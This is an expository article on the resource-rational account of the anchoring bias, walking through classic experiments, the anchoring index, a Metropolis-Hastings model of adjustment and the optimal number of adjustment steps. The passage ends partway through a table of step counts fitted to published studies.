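# Anchoring as a Short Chain of Adjustments: The Resource-Rational Account of Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman

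## What anchoring is and what a theory of it must explain

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, called the anchor, even when that number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have found the effect in salary negotiations, purchases and criminal sentencing as well as in laboratory quizzes.

In 2012 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Noah Goodman proposed that people look for an answer by small random steps, starting at the anchor and stopping early because every step takes time. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), which they wrote with Quentin Huys, develops the idea further and argues that stopping early is a sensible way to use a limited mind. This resource-rational model and its several rivals all try to explain a body of experiments that goes back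 to the early 1970s.

### The 1974 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, then estimated the true percentage by moving up or down from the number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

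In their other demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman gave people no starting number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the falling sequence and 512 for the rising one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers from the left and then extrapolated from this partial product to a final answer. Unlike the spin of a wheel, a partial product is relevant to the answer. After four numbers, it is 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one. If people tend to extrapolate too little, both groups should guess too low and the rising group should guess lower, which is what happened.

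Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by anchoring and adjustment. People start from an initial value, adjust it to take account of what they know, and usually adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman also applied the idea to betting. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a probability of .48) than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (.50). They also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (.52). In both comparisons they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman thought people had started from the 90% and the 10% and not adjusted far enough. They did not explain why adjustment stops where it does, and most of the later theories are attempts to do so.

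The basic effect has replicated. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a version of the African question that asked for the number of countries, with an anchor of 65 or 12 in the wording. The mean answers were 48.22 and 26.36, respectively. People who were first asked whether the tallest redwood is more or less than 1,000 feet tall guessed 839 feet on average, while those first asked about 85 feet guessed 165. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the whole literature, covers 2,601 effect sizes and puts the average at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology and remains large after corrections for publication bias. It also found weaker or null effects when the anchor came from a random device, so the wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, is probably not typical.

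### Two questions, two measures

Most experiments since 1974 have kept the two questions and dropped the wheel. Participants first judge whether a quantity is more or less than a given number, then estimate the quantity. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman turned this into a standard method in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as anchors. This makes the anchors for a river's length and a city's population comparably extreme, so researchers can pool results across questions.

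They summed up the size of the effect in the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 36%. An index of 0% means the anchor made no difference, and 100% means the two groups' estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of just under 50% across 15 quantities.

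The numbers on the wheel and in the two-question procedure are provided anchors: the experimenter supplies them. A self-generated anchor is one that people recall unaided. Asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many Americans think of 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and work downwards because they know the air is thinner up there. No experimenter can hand out high and low versions of a number that people find for themselves, so researchers measure these cases by relative adjustment, the share of the distance from the anchor to the correct value that an estimate covers:

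relative adjustment = (estimate − anchor) ÷ (correct value − anchor)

Water boils at roughly 160°F on the summit. Someone who starts at 212°F and answers 173°F has covered 39 of the 52 degrees, a relative adjustment of 75%. A lower relative adjustment means a stronger bias, the reverse of the anchoring index. If people cover the same share *s* of the distance whether they start high or low, the gap between their estimates is (1 − *s*) times the gap between the anchors, so the anchoring index is 1 − *s*. A relative adjustment of 75% then corresponds to an index of 25%.

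Both measures are better at detecting anchoring in groups than at measuring susceptibility as a stable trait of individuals. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* reports an experiment in which participants learned about anchoring beforehand and were told to resist it. The effect still appeared on 14 of 18 questions. But when the researchers used four different formulas to score each person's susceptibility, none of the scores was reliable.

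### Why it looked irrational

In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's statistical intuitions and concluded that probability theory could serve as the basis for models of human inference. Anchoring was among the findings that turned opinion against this view. The idea of a posterior helps explain why.

A person's posterior is their probability distribution over an unknown quantity, given everything they know. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Everest may know that water freezes at 32°F, that it boils at 212°F at sea level, and that its boiling point falls with air pressure. These facts make 170°F fairly plausible, 205°F less plausible and 230°F very implausible. Probability theory specifies how to combine the facts into such a distribution, and a good estimate has a small expected error under it.

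Now suppose the person watches a wheel stop at 65. The spin carries no information about the United Nations, so the posterior for the share of African countries is the same as if it had stopped at 10. Someone who answers from the posterior should give the same estimate in both cases, apart from chance variation, so the posterior cannot explain a 20-point gap between the groups' medians.

This argument is weaker for the ordinary two-question procedure. In everyday conversation, people who ask whether something costs more or less than $500 usually have a reason to mention $500, so a listener who knows little about the price can reasonably treat the question as a hint. Lieder and colleagues agree, and think this may be why people start from such numbers at all. But hints do not explain why a number from a wheel spun in plain view, or the last digits of a person's own social security number,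 can also work as an anchor.

### From satisficing to resource-rationality

The charge of irrationality assumes that a rational person reasons exactly as probability theory prescribes. One reply is that nobody could, because the work of exact probabilistic reasoning can grow exponentially with the number of facts involved. Someone who insisted on it might die before reaching a first conclusion.

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rational choice has to take the chooser's limits into account, an idea he called bounded rationality. Choosing the best move in chess, for example, would mean considering about 10^120 possible continuations. Simon thought the strategy suited to a limited chooser was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. He gave some formal examples of how to decide what is good enough and how long to look for it, but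 no general theory.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes, so it keeps thinking only while the expected benefit outweighs them. Good did not make this mathematically precise, and he did not account for the time and effort needed to work out how much to think. In the 1990s the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-workers dealt with this problem by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. At least one program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

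Resource-rationality applies the same standard to people, who are resource-rational if they make the best possible use of their limited time and computing capacity. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, contrast it with the looser use of "bounded rationality" that followed Tversky and Kahneman, in which researchers often attributed a bias to cognitive limits without saying what the limits were or how they produced the bias. In a resource-rational analysis, the modeller has to state the problem, assume a set of elementary mental operations and how much time and computation each takes, derive the strategy that makes the best use of those resources, and compare it with what people do. If the fit is poor, the modeller revises the assumptions. This is reasonable scientific practice, but the more the assumptions have been adjusted to produce a good fit, the weaker the evidence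 that fit provides.

Lieder and colleagues treat sampling as the elementary operation in numerical estimation. To sample from a distribution is to draw values at random, each with a frequency in proportion to its probability. If a person's posterior gives a 30% chance that water on Everest boils between 150°F and 160°F, about three draws in ten will fall in that range. A person who can sample can report a single draw instead of surveying the whole posterior. Even one fair draw can take too much work when many facts bear on the answer, so in the resource-rational model the mind approaches one gradually, through a Markov chain (a random sequence in which each value depends only on the one before). If people estimate this way, insufficient adjustment could be the best policy for someone whose time is valuable, and the bias alone would not show that they are irrational.

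### What a theory has to fit

The average effect is 0.8 standard deviations, but its size varies widely. About 94% of the variation among the results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reflects real differences between studies, not sampling error. Because the size of the bias depends heavily on circumstances, a theory must explain what makes it larger or smaller as well as why it exists. Five findings matter most for such a theory.

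- Distance. The further the anchor lies from the correct value, the larger the bias. Russo and Schoemaker (1989) added 400 to the last three digits of business students' telephone numbers and asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year. The students' mean estimates of the date rose in a straight line with the anchor, although the right answer is 451. The line does not go on for ever: Chapman and Johnson found in 1994 that raising an already absurd anchor adds less than raising a realistic one by the same amount.

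- Uncertainty. People lean on the anchor more when they are less sure. Across Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 quantities, the correlation between confidence and the anchoring index was −0.68.

- Knowledge. In a 1996 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people who thought they knew a lot about how many countries belong to the United Nations resisted the anchor, and people who thought they knew little did not. Expertise in other settings has reduced the bias without removing it.

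- Mental load. Epley and Gilovich (2006) had people estimate from self-generated anchors while holding an eight-letter string in memory. Their relative adjustment was 72%, against 101% for people with nothing to memorise. Time pressure and alcohol also shrink adjustments. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that load strengthens the pull of provided anchors too.

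- Incentives. If people stop adjusting to save effort, money for accuracy ought to make them go further. With self-generated anchors it does. With provided anchors it usually has not, as in 1974, though Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that it can when people know in which direction to adjust. The pooled evidence does not settle the matter. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the big meta-analysis, studies that offered incentives tended to find smaller effects, but the 1,968-person experiment, which varied incentives directly, found no such difference.

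## Estimation as a chain of small adjustments

Tversky and Kahneman did not say how people get from the anchor to their answer. In the resource-rational model, people start from the anchor, try small random changes to their current estimate, keep some and drop others, and report the value they have reached after a limited number of tries. This procedure alone explains why a short search leaves estimates close to the anchor. The number of tries worth making is calculated separately and depends on how much time and errors matter.

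### The rule for a single step

The search uses only two mental operations. One randomly changes the current estimate, and the other compares the new value with the old one and keeps or drops the change.

1. Take the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Draw a random change, with a rise and a fall of the same size equally likely, and add it to the current estimate to get a candidate.
3. If the candidate is more probable than the current estimate under the posterior, move to it.
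4. If it is less probable, divide its probability by that of the current estimate, and move to it with a probability equal to the result. Otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat from step 2 as often as planned, then report the current estimate.

Statisticians call this the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm and use it to draw values from distributions too complicated to handle directly. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed it as a model of how people adjust from an anchor.

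For an example, suppose that the posterior is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of a value *x* is then proportional to e^(−x²/2). Suppose also that the anchor is 3. To put this in terms of Mount Everest, someone's posterior for the boiling point might have a mean of 160°F and a standard deviation of about 17°F, so that the familiar 212°F lies three standard deviations above the mean. Five steps might go like this:

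| Step | Current estimate | Candidate | Candidate's probability ÷ current estimate's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 | moves to 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.29 | 29% chance of moving; stays at 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 4.8 | moves to 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 55% chance of moving; moves to 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | moves to 0.9 |

In step 2, for instance, the ratio is e^(−2.7²/2) ÷ e^(−2.2²/2) = e^(−1.225), or about 0.29. Another run would produce different candidates and different chance outcomes. Someone who stopped here would report 0.9, which is about 176°F for Everest, and would have moved 70% of the way from the anchor to the mean.

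The person in this example never needs to know which way the answer lies. They try 2.7, find it less plausible than 2.2, and happen to stay at 2.2. In step 4 they move the wrong way. The rule allows this because someone who refused every less probable value would end up at the single most probable value and stay there. Accepting some of them makes the chain visit each value in proportion to its probability.

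To see why, suppose 165°F is three times as probable as 185°F. From either value, the chain is equally likely to propose a jump to the other. It always accepts the jump to 165°F, but accepts the jump to 185°F only one time in three. The chain therefore jumps equally often in each direction only when it spends three times as long at 165°F as at 185°F, which matches the ratio of their probabilities. The same holds for every pair of values, so over a long run the chain's values follow the posterior.

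The rule also takes little computation, because it compares only two probabilities at a time, without needing to add up the probabilities of all possible answers.

### Burn-in, and one imperfect sample

The balancing argument does not depend on where the chain started, so the starting point eventually stops affecting its values. Lieder and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated chains that start from a low, a medium and a high anchor. The values in the second half of each long run have the same distribution. After about 25 steps, however, the estimates still lean towards their anchors, because a chain that moves by small steps takes a while to get from its anchor to the plausible values.

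Statisticians call this early stretch the burn-in. They usually discard its values, because these are biased towards an arbitrary starting point, and they may run a chain for thousands of steps to get past the burn-in. Long runs suit them because a computer takes the steps quickly and they want an accurate picture of the whole posterior, whereas someone answering a quiz question wants one number and has a few seconds.

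The case for answering from a single number came first, in *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014). It began with a puzzle from an earlier study, in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked people questions such as how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best possible predictions from the real distribution of baking times, but individual answers varied about as widely as the posterior distribution, as if each person had drawn one value from it and reported that. Vul and colleagues asked whether relying on so few samples could be sensible.

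They answered that the first sample improves a judgment far more than later ones do. Suppose a person must choose between two options, and the better option's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. A random guess is right half the time. Choosing on the basis of one sample raises this to 67%, and unlimited sampling would raise it only to 75%. Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. Under a normal posterior the best estimate is the mean, and reporting a single sample instead makes the average error 41% larger. Averaging two samples reduces the excess to 22%, and averaging ten reduces it to 5%.

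Sampling takes time that people could spend on their next decision. Vul and colleagues calculated how many samples earn the most reward per unit of time. For estimates on a continuous scale, they found that one sample is best whenever taking ten or fewer samples would double the time a decision takes. They speculated that this condition is realistic for laboratory tasks, in which a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds.

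People's answers may vary because they know different things about cakes, rather than because they sample. Vul and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they asked people several times for the price of a product such as a diamond ring, and each person's guesses varied much less than the guesses of different people. They favoured the view that people reuse earlier samples, partly because two guesses by the same person become less alike as more time passes between them, whereas a fixed difference in knowledge would keep them equally alike.

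A larger gap in the argument is that Vul and colleagues assume each sample is drawn exactly from the posterior and independently of the others. They point out that a Markov chain would need a long burn-in to produce such a sample, and that exact sampling is probably slow, which fits poorly with a few hundred milliseconds per sample. If one exact sample takes thousands of small steps, the argument for limiting time spent on sampling applies to those steps too, and it may be better to stop before the sample is exact.

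In 2012, Lieder and colleagues drew this conclusion, citing an earlier version of the work on single samples. In their model, people report a value from the burn-in, the early part of the chain that a statistician would discard, so the value is an imperfect sample. People who start from the same anchor with the same knowledge will give different answers because the chain moves at random, and their answers will lean towards the anchor because the chain is short. The model therefore accounts for both the wide variation and the bias in human estimates.

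### How quickly the anchor's influence fades

The bias of the search after *t* steps is the gap between the average estimate at that point, taken over many runs, and the average that an endless chain would reach. In 1996 the statisticians Mengersen and Tweedie showed that, under mild conditions, the values of a Metropolis-Hastings chain approach the target distribution geometrically, which means that the remaining discrepancy is at most a constant multiplied by a fraction *r* once for every step. The 2012 paper used their theorem to prove that the bias shrinks in the same way. Lieder and colleagues later wrote the bound with the initial distance as the constant:

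bias after *t* steps ≤ (*a* − *x*) · *r*^*t*

Here *a* is the anchor, *x* is the value the search approaches, and *r* is the share of the bias that remains after each step. (For an anchor below *x*, the bound applies to the size of the gap.) If *r* is 0.8 and the anchor is 52°F too high, the bias falls to 41.6°F after one step, 33.3°F after two and 17.0°F after five. The first step removes 10.4°F and the fifth only 4.3°F, because each step improves accuracy less than the one before it.

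Now suppose that the bound is tight, so that the bias equals the right-hand side. Then the average estimate minus *x* is (*a* − *x*) · *r*^*t*. Adding *x* to both sides and collecting terms gives

average estimate ≈ *a* · *r*^*t* + (1 − *r*^*t*) · *x*

The model's predicted estimate is a weighted average of the anchor and the value the search moves toward. The weight on the anchor is 1 when people take no steps, so they answer with the anchor itself, and it falls close to 0 after many steps.

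The weight is also the anchoring index. Whatever the anchor, the average estimate covers a share 1 − *r*^*t* of the distance to *x*, which is the relative adjustment measured towards *x*. When a high-anchor group and a low-anchor group cover the same share, the index is the share left over, *r*^*t*. (The index uses medians and the formula uses means, but the two agree when estimates spread evenly around their centre.)

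For the wheel of fortune, the index of 36% means that *r*^*t* is 0.36. The group that started from 10 gave a median of 25, and solving the formula for *x* gives about 34%. On this reading, both groups were heading for about 34% and stopped roughly two-thirds of the way there. The formula fits the result, but this is not evidence for the model, because the formula has two unknowns and the experiment supplied only two medians. Experiments with more than two anchors are more informative, because the formula predicts that estimates rise in a straight line with the anchor, as they did when Russo and Schoemaker asked about Attila the Hun.

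The index also can't be used to infer how many steps people took, because a few large adjustments can produce the same average as many small ones. An index of about 50%, the average that Jacowitz and Kahneman found, fits three steps if each leaves 80% of the bias in place, or seven steps if each leaves 90%.

Lieder and colleagues define *x* in the formula as the correct value, but a chain settles around the posterior mean, and the two differ when people's beliefs are wrong. For example, people who saw no anchor put Attila's defeat at about AD 953 on average, although the right date is 451. Someone who started at 600 and kept adjusting would therefore move further from the truth. If the posterior mean lies beyond the correct value, a long search will overshoot, which explains how a relative adjustment can exceed 100%, as it did slightly among Epley and Gilovich's participants who had nothing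 to memorise.

The other qualification is that the bound is tighter for some anchors than for others. Suppose the posterior and the random changes are both standard normal. From an anchor one standard deviation above the mean, the first step removes on average 29% of the distance, but from five standard deviations above, it removes only about 8%. Far from the mean, the chain accepts nearly every inward candidate and rejects most outward ones, so it moves inward by about 0.4 standard deviations per step regardless of the remaining distance. With a fixed number of steps, raising an already extreme anchor should therefore shift estimates more than raising a realistic one by the same amount. Chapman and Johnson found the opposite, so for absurd anchors either the number of steps must change or something besides the chain must affect the estimates.

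### Why uncertainty slows the search

People rely more on anchors when they are less sure of the answer. The model attributes this to the shape of the posterior. A confident person's posterior is narrow and steep, so moving an estimate slightly away from the plausible region makes it much less probable. An uncertain person's posterior is wide and nearly flat, so neighbouring values seem about equally plausible.

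Suppose again that the anchor is 3 and the mean is 0, and that each proposed change is 0.8 in a random direction. For a confident person, with a standard deviation of 1, an outward move to 3.8 has a 7% chance of acceptance. For an uncertain person, with a standard deviation of 10, the same move has a 97% chance. Inward moves are always accepted in both cases. The confident person therefore moves inward by 0.37 per try on average, while the uncertain person moves inward by only 0.01, because outward moves cancel almost all the inward ones. After the same number of tries, the uncertain person is still near the anchor, so *r* in the formula for the average estimate is closer to 1.

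This explanation relies on the two people making changes of the same size. If the uncertain person had an anchor of 30 instead of 3 and tried changes of 8 instead of 0.8, the search would match the confident person's at ten times the scale and cover the same share of the distance in the same number of steps. Lieder and colleagues fitted a single average step size to all the questions in an experiment, so uncertainty did slow their simulated searches. The fits do not show whether people take larger steps when they know less, and Lieder and colleagues leave open how people might learn a suitable step size from experience.

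For a related reason, the search is slower on difficult problems. The 2012 paper proved its results for a single unknown number, where the exact solution is easy to calculate, and acknowledged that a reader might doubt whether they extend further. It answered that geometric convergence also holds for many problems with a large number of interacting unknowns, but with *r* closer to 1. A person who takes the same few steps on a harder problem would then keep more of the bias.

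### Whether the brain runs this algorithm

In 2012, Lieder and colleagues called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm a metaphor for the mind's own methods. In the later paper, they concede that the algorithm makes a questionable assumption, that people can work out exactly how well each candidate fits what they know. They claim that methods which improve an answer step by step have diminishing returns. Their examples include gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly changes its answer in the direction that most reduces the error, and predictive coding, a theory on which the brain keeps correcting its guesses about what is causing its sensory input. If early steps help more than later ones, and every step takes the same time, further steps eventually stop being worth taking. Someone who stops at that point will usually still be some way from the best answer.

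If people covered a fixed 20% of the remaining distance at every step, with no randomness, their average estimate would follow the same formula and the anchoring index would be the same. The theory would therefore still hold if people turned out not to sample, but it is also harder to test, because a good fit to average estimates supports gradual adjustment in general without showing that people use this particular algorithm.

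Random sampling adds a prediction about the spread of answers. Without randomness, people with the same knowledge and anchor would all give the same estimate after the same number of steps. If they sample, their estimates will differ, and with more steps the spread will come to match their uncertainty. Testing this requires measuring what each person believes before seeing the anchor. Most anchoring experiments do not measure this because they compare estimates between groups.

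## How many adjustments are worth their cost

The resource-rational model assumes that people stop searching at about the point where the next adjustment would cost more than the accuracy it brings. Lieder and colleagues write the problem as a choice of the number of steps, *t*, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

expected error cost after *t* steps + *γ* · *t*

The error cost is the distance between the estimate and the true value. The cost per adjustment, *γ* (gamma), is measured in the same units. If *γ* is 0.3, one more adjustment costs as much as being 0.3 units further from the true value.

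In 2012, Lieder and colleagues derived the cost of one adjustment, *γ*, from the cost of a second and the number of adjustments a person makes per second. In one condition of a bus-prediction experiment reported in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018), participants lost 30 points per second and 10 points per unit of error, so a second cost as much as 3 units of error. If people make ten adjustments a second, *γ* is 0.3. The ten is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how long an adjustment takes.

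### When to stop

Let *M* be the distance from the anchor to the value the search approaches. If the bound on the bias is tight, the bias after *t* steps is *M* · *r*^*t*, where *r* is again the share left after each step. Some error remains however long the search runs, because the person does not know the answer, but this part is the same for every *t* and can't affect the choice. If each unit of bias adds one unit to the error cost, the sum to minimise is

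total cost = *M* · *r*^*t* + *γ* · *t*

Suppose that *M* is 4, *r* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.3. The first step cuts the bias from 4 to 3.2, which saves 0.8 and costs 0.3. Each step removes a fifth of the current bias, which is more than the cost of 0.3 only while the bias is above 1.5. The bias falls to 3.2, 2.56, 2.05, 1.64 and then 1.31, so this person should stop after five steps.

Calculus gives a general formula. As *t* grows, the error cost falls at the rate *M* · ln(1/*r*) · *r*^*t*, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the time cost rises at the rate *γ*. The total is smallest where the two rates are equal:

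*M* · ln(1/*r*) · *r*^*t* = *γ*

Solving for *t* gives the best number of steps, *t**:

*t** = ln(*M* · ln(1/*r*) ÷ *γ*) ÷ ln(1/*r*)

Dividing both sides of the first equation by ln(1/*r*) gives the bias that is left at that point:

remaining bias = *γ* ÷ ln(1/*r*)

In the example, ln(1/0.8) is 0.223, so *t** is ln(4 × 0.223 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 0.223, or about 4.9 steps. The remaining bias is 0.3 ÷ 0.223, or about 1.34. *t** is slightly below five because the formula allows fractions of a step.

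The 2012 paper's formula for *t** has an extra factor of *M* in front of one of its logarithms. The derivation above shows that the factor does not belong there. Including it would also make the best number of steps about 26 for a distance of 8 and less than zero for a distance of 2. The paper's formula for the remaining bias is correct, so the extra factor is probably a misprint.

### What makes the best number larger or smaller

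The best number of adjustments depends on the logarithm of the cost per adjustment, so it changes slowly. In the example, halving the cost adds about three adjustments, and dividing it by ten adds about ten, raising the best number from 5 to about 15. The remaining bias is proportional to the cost, so the same tenfold reduction lowers it from 1.34 to 0.13.

If the anchor is closer than *γ* ÷ ln(1/*r*), the best policy is to report it without adjusting. In the example, this applies to any anchor within 1.34 units.

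As problems get harder, *r* gets closer to 1, and the best number of steps first rises and then falls. With *M* at 4 and *γ* at 0.3, it is 3.2 when *r* is 0.5, 4.9 when *r* is 0.8, and 3.2 again when *r* is 0.9. A few steps are enough when each removes much of the bias, but when each removes very little, taking many is not worth the time. The remaining bias keeps growing, from 0.43 to 1.34 to 2.85, and when *r* reaches 0.95 the person should give the anchor as the answer. Lieder and colleagues concluded in 2012 that people who use their time well will probably be more biased on difficult everyday problems than on quiz questions, but they said that this remained to be shown.

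The resource-rational account assumes that extra time reduces the bias. Epley and Gilovich's finding that time pressure shrinks adjustments from self-generated anchors supports this assumption. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 participants in which time pressure did not move estimates closer to the anchor. The studies tested a formal version of the older idea that adjustment ends too early. The resource-rational model differs in letting people step in both directions, but it makes the same prediction about time. Two of the four studies are weak evidence, though, because they used new response formats to allow faster answers and found no anchoring at all, which left no bias for time pressure to increase.

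### The simulations of 2012

The formula assumes that the bound is tight and that a unit of bias counts as a unit of error cost. Lieder and colleagues also simulated the search itself. They used a single unknown number with a normal posterior, started the search at the prior mean, and placed the posterior mean at five distances from that start, ranging from one to five standard deviations. For each distance, and for many ratios of time cost to error cost, they looked for the number of steps that gave the best result after subtracting the cost of time.

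Over a large part of the range, the best number of adjustments was about ten or fewer, roughly a hundredth of what statisticians usually recommend for such chains. It rose as the starting point got further away, but stayed low even for the furthest one. Lieder and colleagues found the same pattern in their later paper, with a standard normal posterior and standard normal changes.

The result doesn't depend on a precise value for the cost of time, because the best number of adjustments changes slowly with that cost. But it doesn't hold when the cost is extremely low, so someone with all afternoon to answer one question should make many more than ten adjustments. The simulations also compare only different numbers of adjustments within one algorithm. In 2012, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman acknowledged that they had not compared this algorithm with other ways of estimating under time pressure,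 so "optimal" here means the best time to stop for a person who already searches this way.

The harm from the remaining bias depends on what the estimate is for. In a separate simulation, Lieder and colleagues simulated a person predicting whether an event would happen, using 16 samples from a belief that was biased by varying amounts. The number of correct predictions stayed near its maximum over a wide range of biases, especially when the event was easy to predict. For example, suppose the real chance of rain is 80%, and a person draws 16 samples, predicts whatever the majority show, and tosses a coin if they tie. With an unbiased belief, this person is right 80% of the time. If the bias lowers the believed chance of rain to 70%, the person is still right 77% of the time, because most sets of 16 samples still contain more rain than no rain. Accuracy drops a lot only when the bias brings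 the believed chance close to 50% or below.

A small bias does limited harm to numerical estimates too. Under the Everest posterior used earlier, which has a standard deviation of 17°F, a single exact sample is off by about 19°F on average. A sample with the same spread but centred 17°F too high is off by about 24°F. Removing the bias reduces the average error by less than 5°F because most of the error comes from the person's ignorance. The simple formula counts the full 17°F of bias as error, so it overstates the benefit of the last few steps. Someone who is already close to the plausible values should stop even earlier than the formula implies.

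### Why the bias should stop growing with distance

The remaining bias, *γ* ÷ ln(1/*r*), does not depend on *M*. If people choose the best number of steps for each question, they take more steps from a distant anchor and finish with the same bias as from a near one. But people's bias grows with the anchor's distance from the correct value, and the resource-rational model is supposed to explain this increase.

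The table gives both cases for *r* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.3.

| Distance from the anchor | Best number of steps | Bias after the best number | Bias after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 1.34 | 2.62 |

Each doubling of the distance calls for about three more steps, which remove exactly the bias that the doubling adds. If people take five steps on every question, the bias doubles whenever the distance does.

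The model therefore explains the distance effect only if the number of steps stays the same from one question to the next. Lieder and colleagues do say that the bias grows linearly with distance "after a fixed number of adjustments". But in 2012 they had suggested that people might choose the number of steps based on their estimate of the initial bias. If people did this accurately, they would take more steps from more distant anchors, and the distance effect would disappear for all but the nearest anchors.

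### One number for many questions

In an appendix to the later paper, Lieder and colleagues suppose that people, who do not know the true values in advance, choose the one number of steps that works best on average across the estimation problems in their environment. More common problems count for more in the average. For an experiment, the environment is its set of questions.

If *r* and *γ* are the same for every question, the best single number of steps to use for all questions comes from the earlier formula with the average distance in place of *M*. When distances of 2, 4 and 8 are equally common, the average is 4.67 and the best number is about 5.6, so five and six steps are almost equally good. At exactly 5.6 steps, the average bias would again be 1.34. Choosing one number for all questions instead of one for each leaves the average bias unchanged, but increases the bias for distant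 anchors and reduces it for near ones.

Ignoring the distance raises the total cost only slightly. Someone who takes the best whole number of steps for each question (two, five and eight) has an average total cost of 2.81, counting both time and bias, compared with 3.03 for someone who always takes five. The difference of 0.22 is smaller than the cost of a single step, so judging the distance is not worthwhile if it takes as long as one adjustment. In that case, a person may do well to take the same number of steps out of habit. This answers part of the problem that I. J. Good left open, of how much time to spend deciding how much to think.

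The argument for ignoring the distance weakens when anchors vary more. With distances of 2, 8 and 32, the best common number is ten or eleven steps, and its average cost is about 0.76 higher than if the number were fitted to each question. The difference equals the cost of two and a half steps, which might be enough time to notice that an anchor is far off. So people should ignore the distance when all their anchors are moderately good, but not when some are absurd.

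### Evidence for a fixed number

In answers to Russo and Schoemaker's question about Attila the Hun, students' estimates rose in a straight line with the anchor. If people had chosen their number of steps to suit the anchor, the estimates would have leveled off at both ends, because those with very high anchors would all have stopped the same distance above the plausible date, and those with very low anchors the same distance below it. Lieder and colleagues simulated the experiment with 29 steps, a number they had fitted to Jacowitz and Kahneman's data, and reproduced the straight line without fitting anything new. The simulation clearly departed from the data only at the highest anchor, where its estimate was more extreme than the students' average.

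This is weaker evidence for a fixed number of adjustments than it looks. When Lieder and his co-authors asked people recruited online for their beliefs about the date, the typical posterior had a mean of AD 953 and a standard deviation of 398 years. If the students' beliefs were similar, anchors from 500 to 1300 all lay within about 1.2 standard deviations of the mean. Someone who chooses how many adjustments to make based on the anchor's distance might make hardly any from anchors that close, and their estimates would then also rise with the anchor. Estimates also varied so much that a repeat with 300 people gave averages with very wide margins of error. Only much more distant anchors could distinguish the two policies.

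Chapman and Johnson found that the bias grew more slowly once the anchors became absurd. This fits neither policy exactly, because the bias would grow steadily if people took a fixed number of steps and would not grow at all if they fitted the number perfectly to the anchor's distance. People may take some extra steps when an anchor is obviously wrong, though fewer than the formula's optimum. That would be reasonable if they can judge the distance only roughly, but Lieder and colleagues do not model this.

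In the bus experiments of 2018, Lieder and colleagues again found that the bias grew linearly with the distance between the anchor and the correct value. Part of this pattern would have appeared without anchoring, because they drew each correct departure time at random from the possible times after the passenger's arrival, so nobody could have known it. If the best prediction is a delay of 8 minutes, a participant who always gives it will be 2 minutes too low when the bus is 10 minutes late and 12 minutes too low when it is 20 minutes late. This participant's errors grow linearly with the true delay, even though they have no bias relative to their own posterior. The experiments are better evidence on whether costs change the size of adjustments than on whether people take a fixed number of steps.

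### Numbers fitted to data

A fixed number within one experiment can still differ between experiments. Lieder and colleagues estimated it for several published studies, by choosing the values that best reproduced people's answers:

| Study | Condition | Fitted number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Jacowitz and Kahneman | provided anchors | 29 |
| Epley and Gilovich (2006) | self-generated anchors | 8 |
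| Epley and Gilovich (2006) | letters to memorise | 14 |
| Epley and Gilovich (2006) | nothing to memorise | 60 |
| Simmons and colleagues, second study | no payment for accuracy | 5 |
| Simmons and colleagues, second study | payment for accuracy | 1,000 |
| Simmons and colleagues, third study | no payment for accuracy | 188 |
| Simmons and colleagues, third study | payment for accuracy | 781 |

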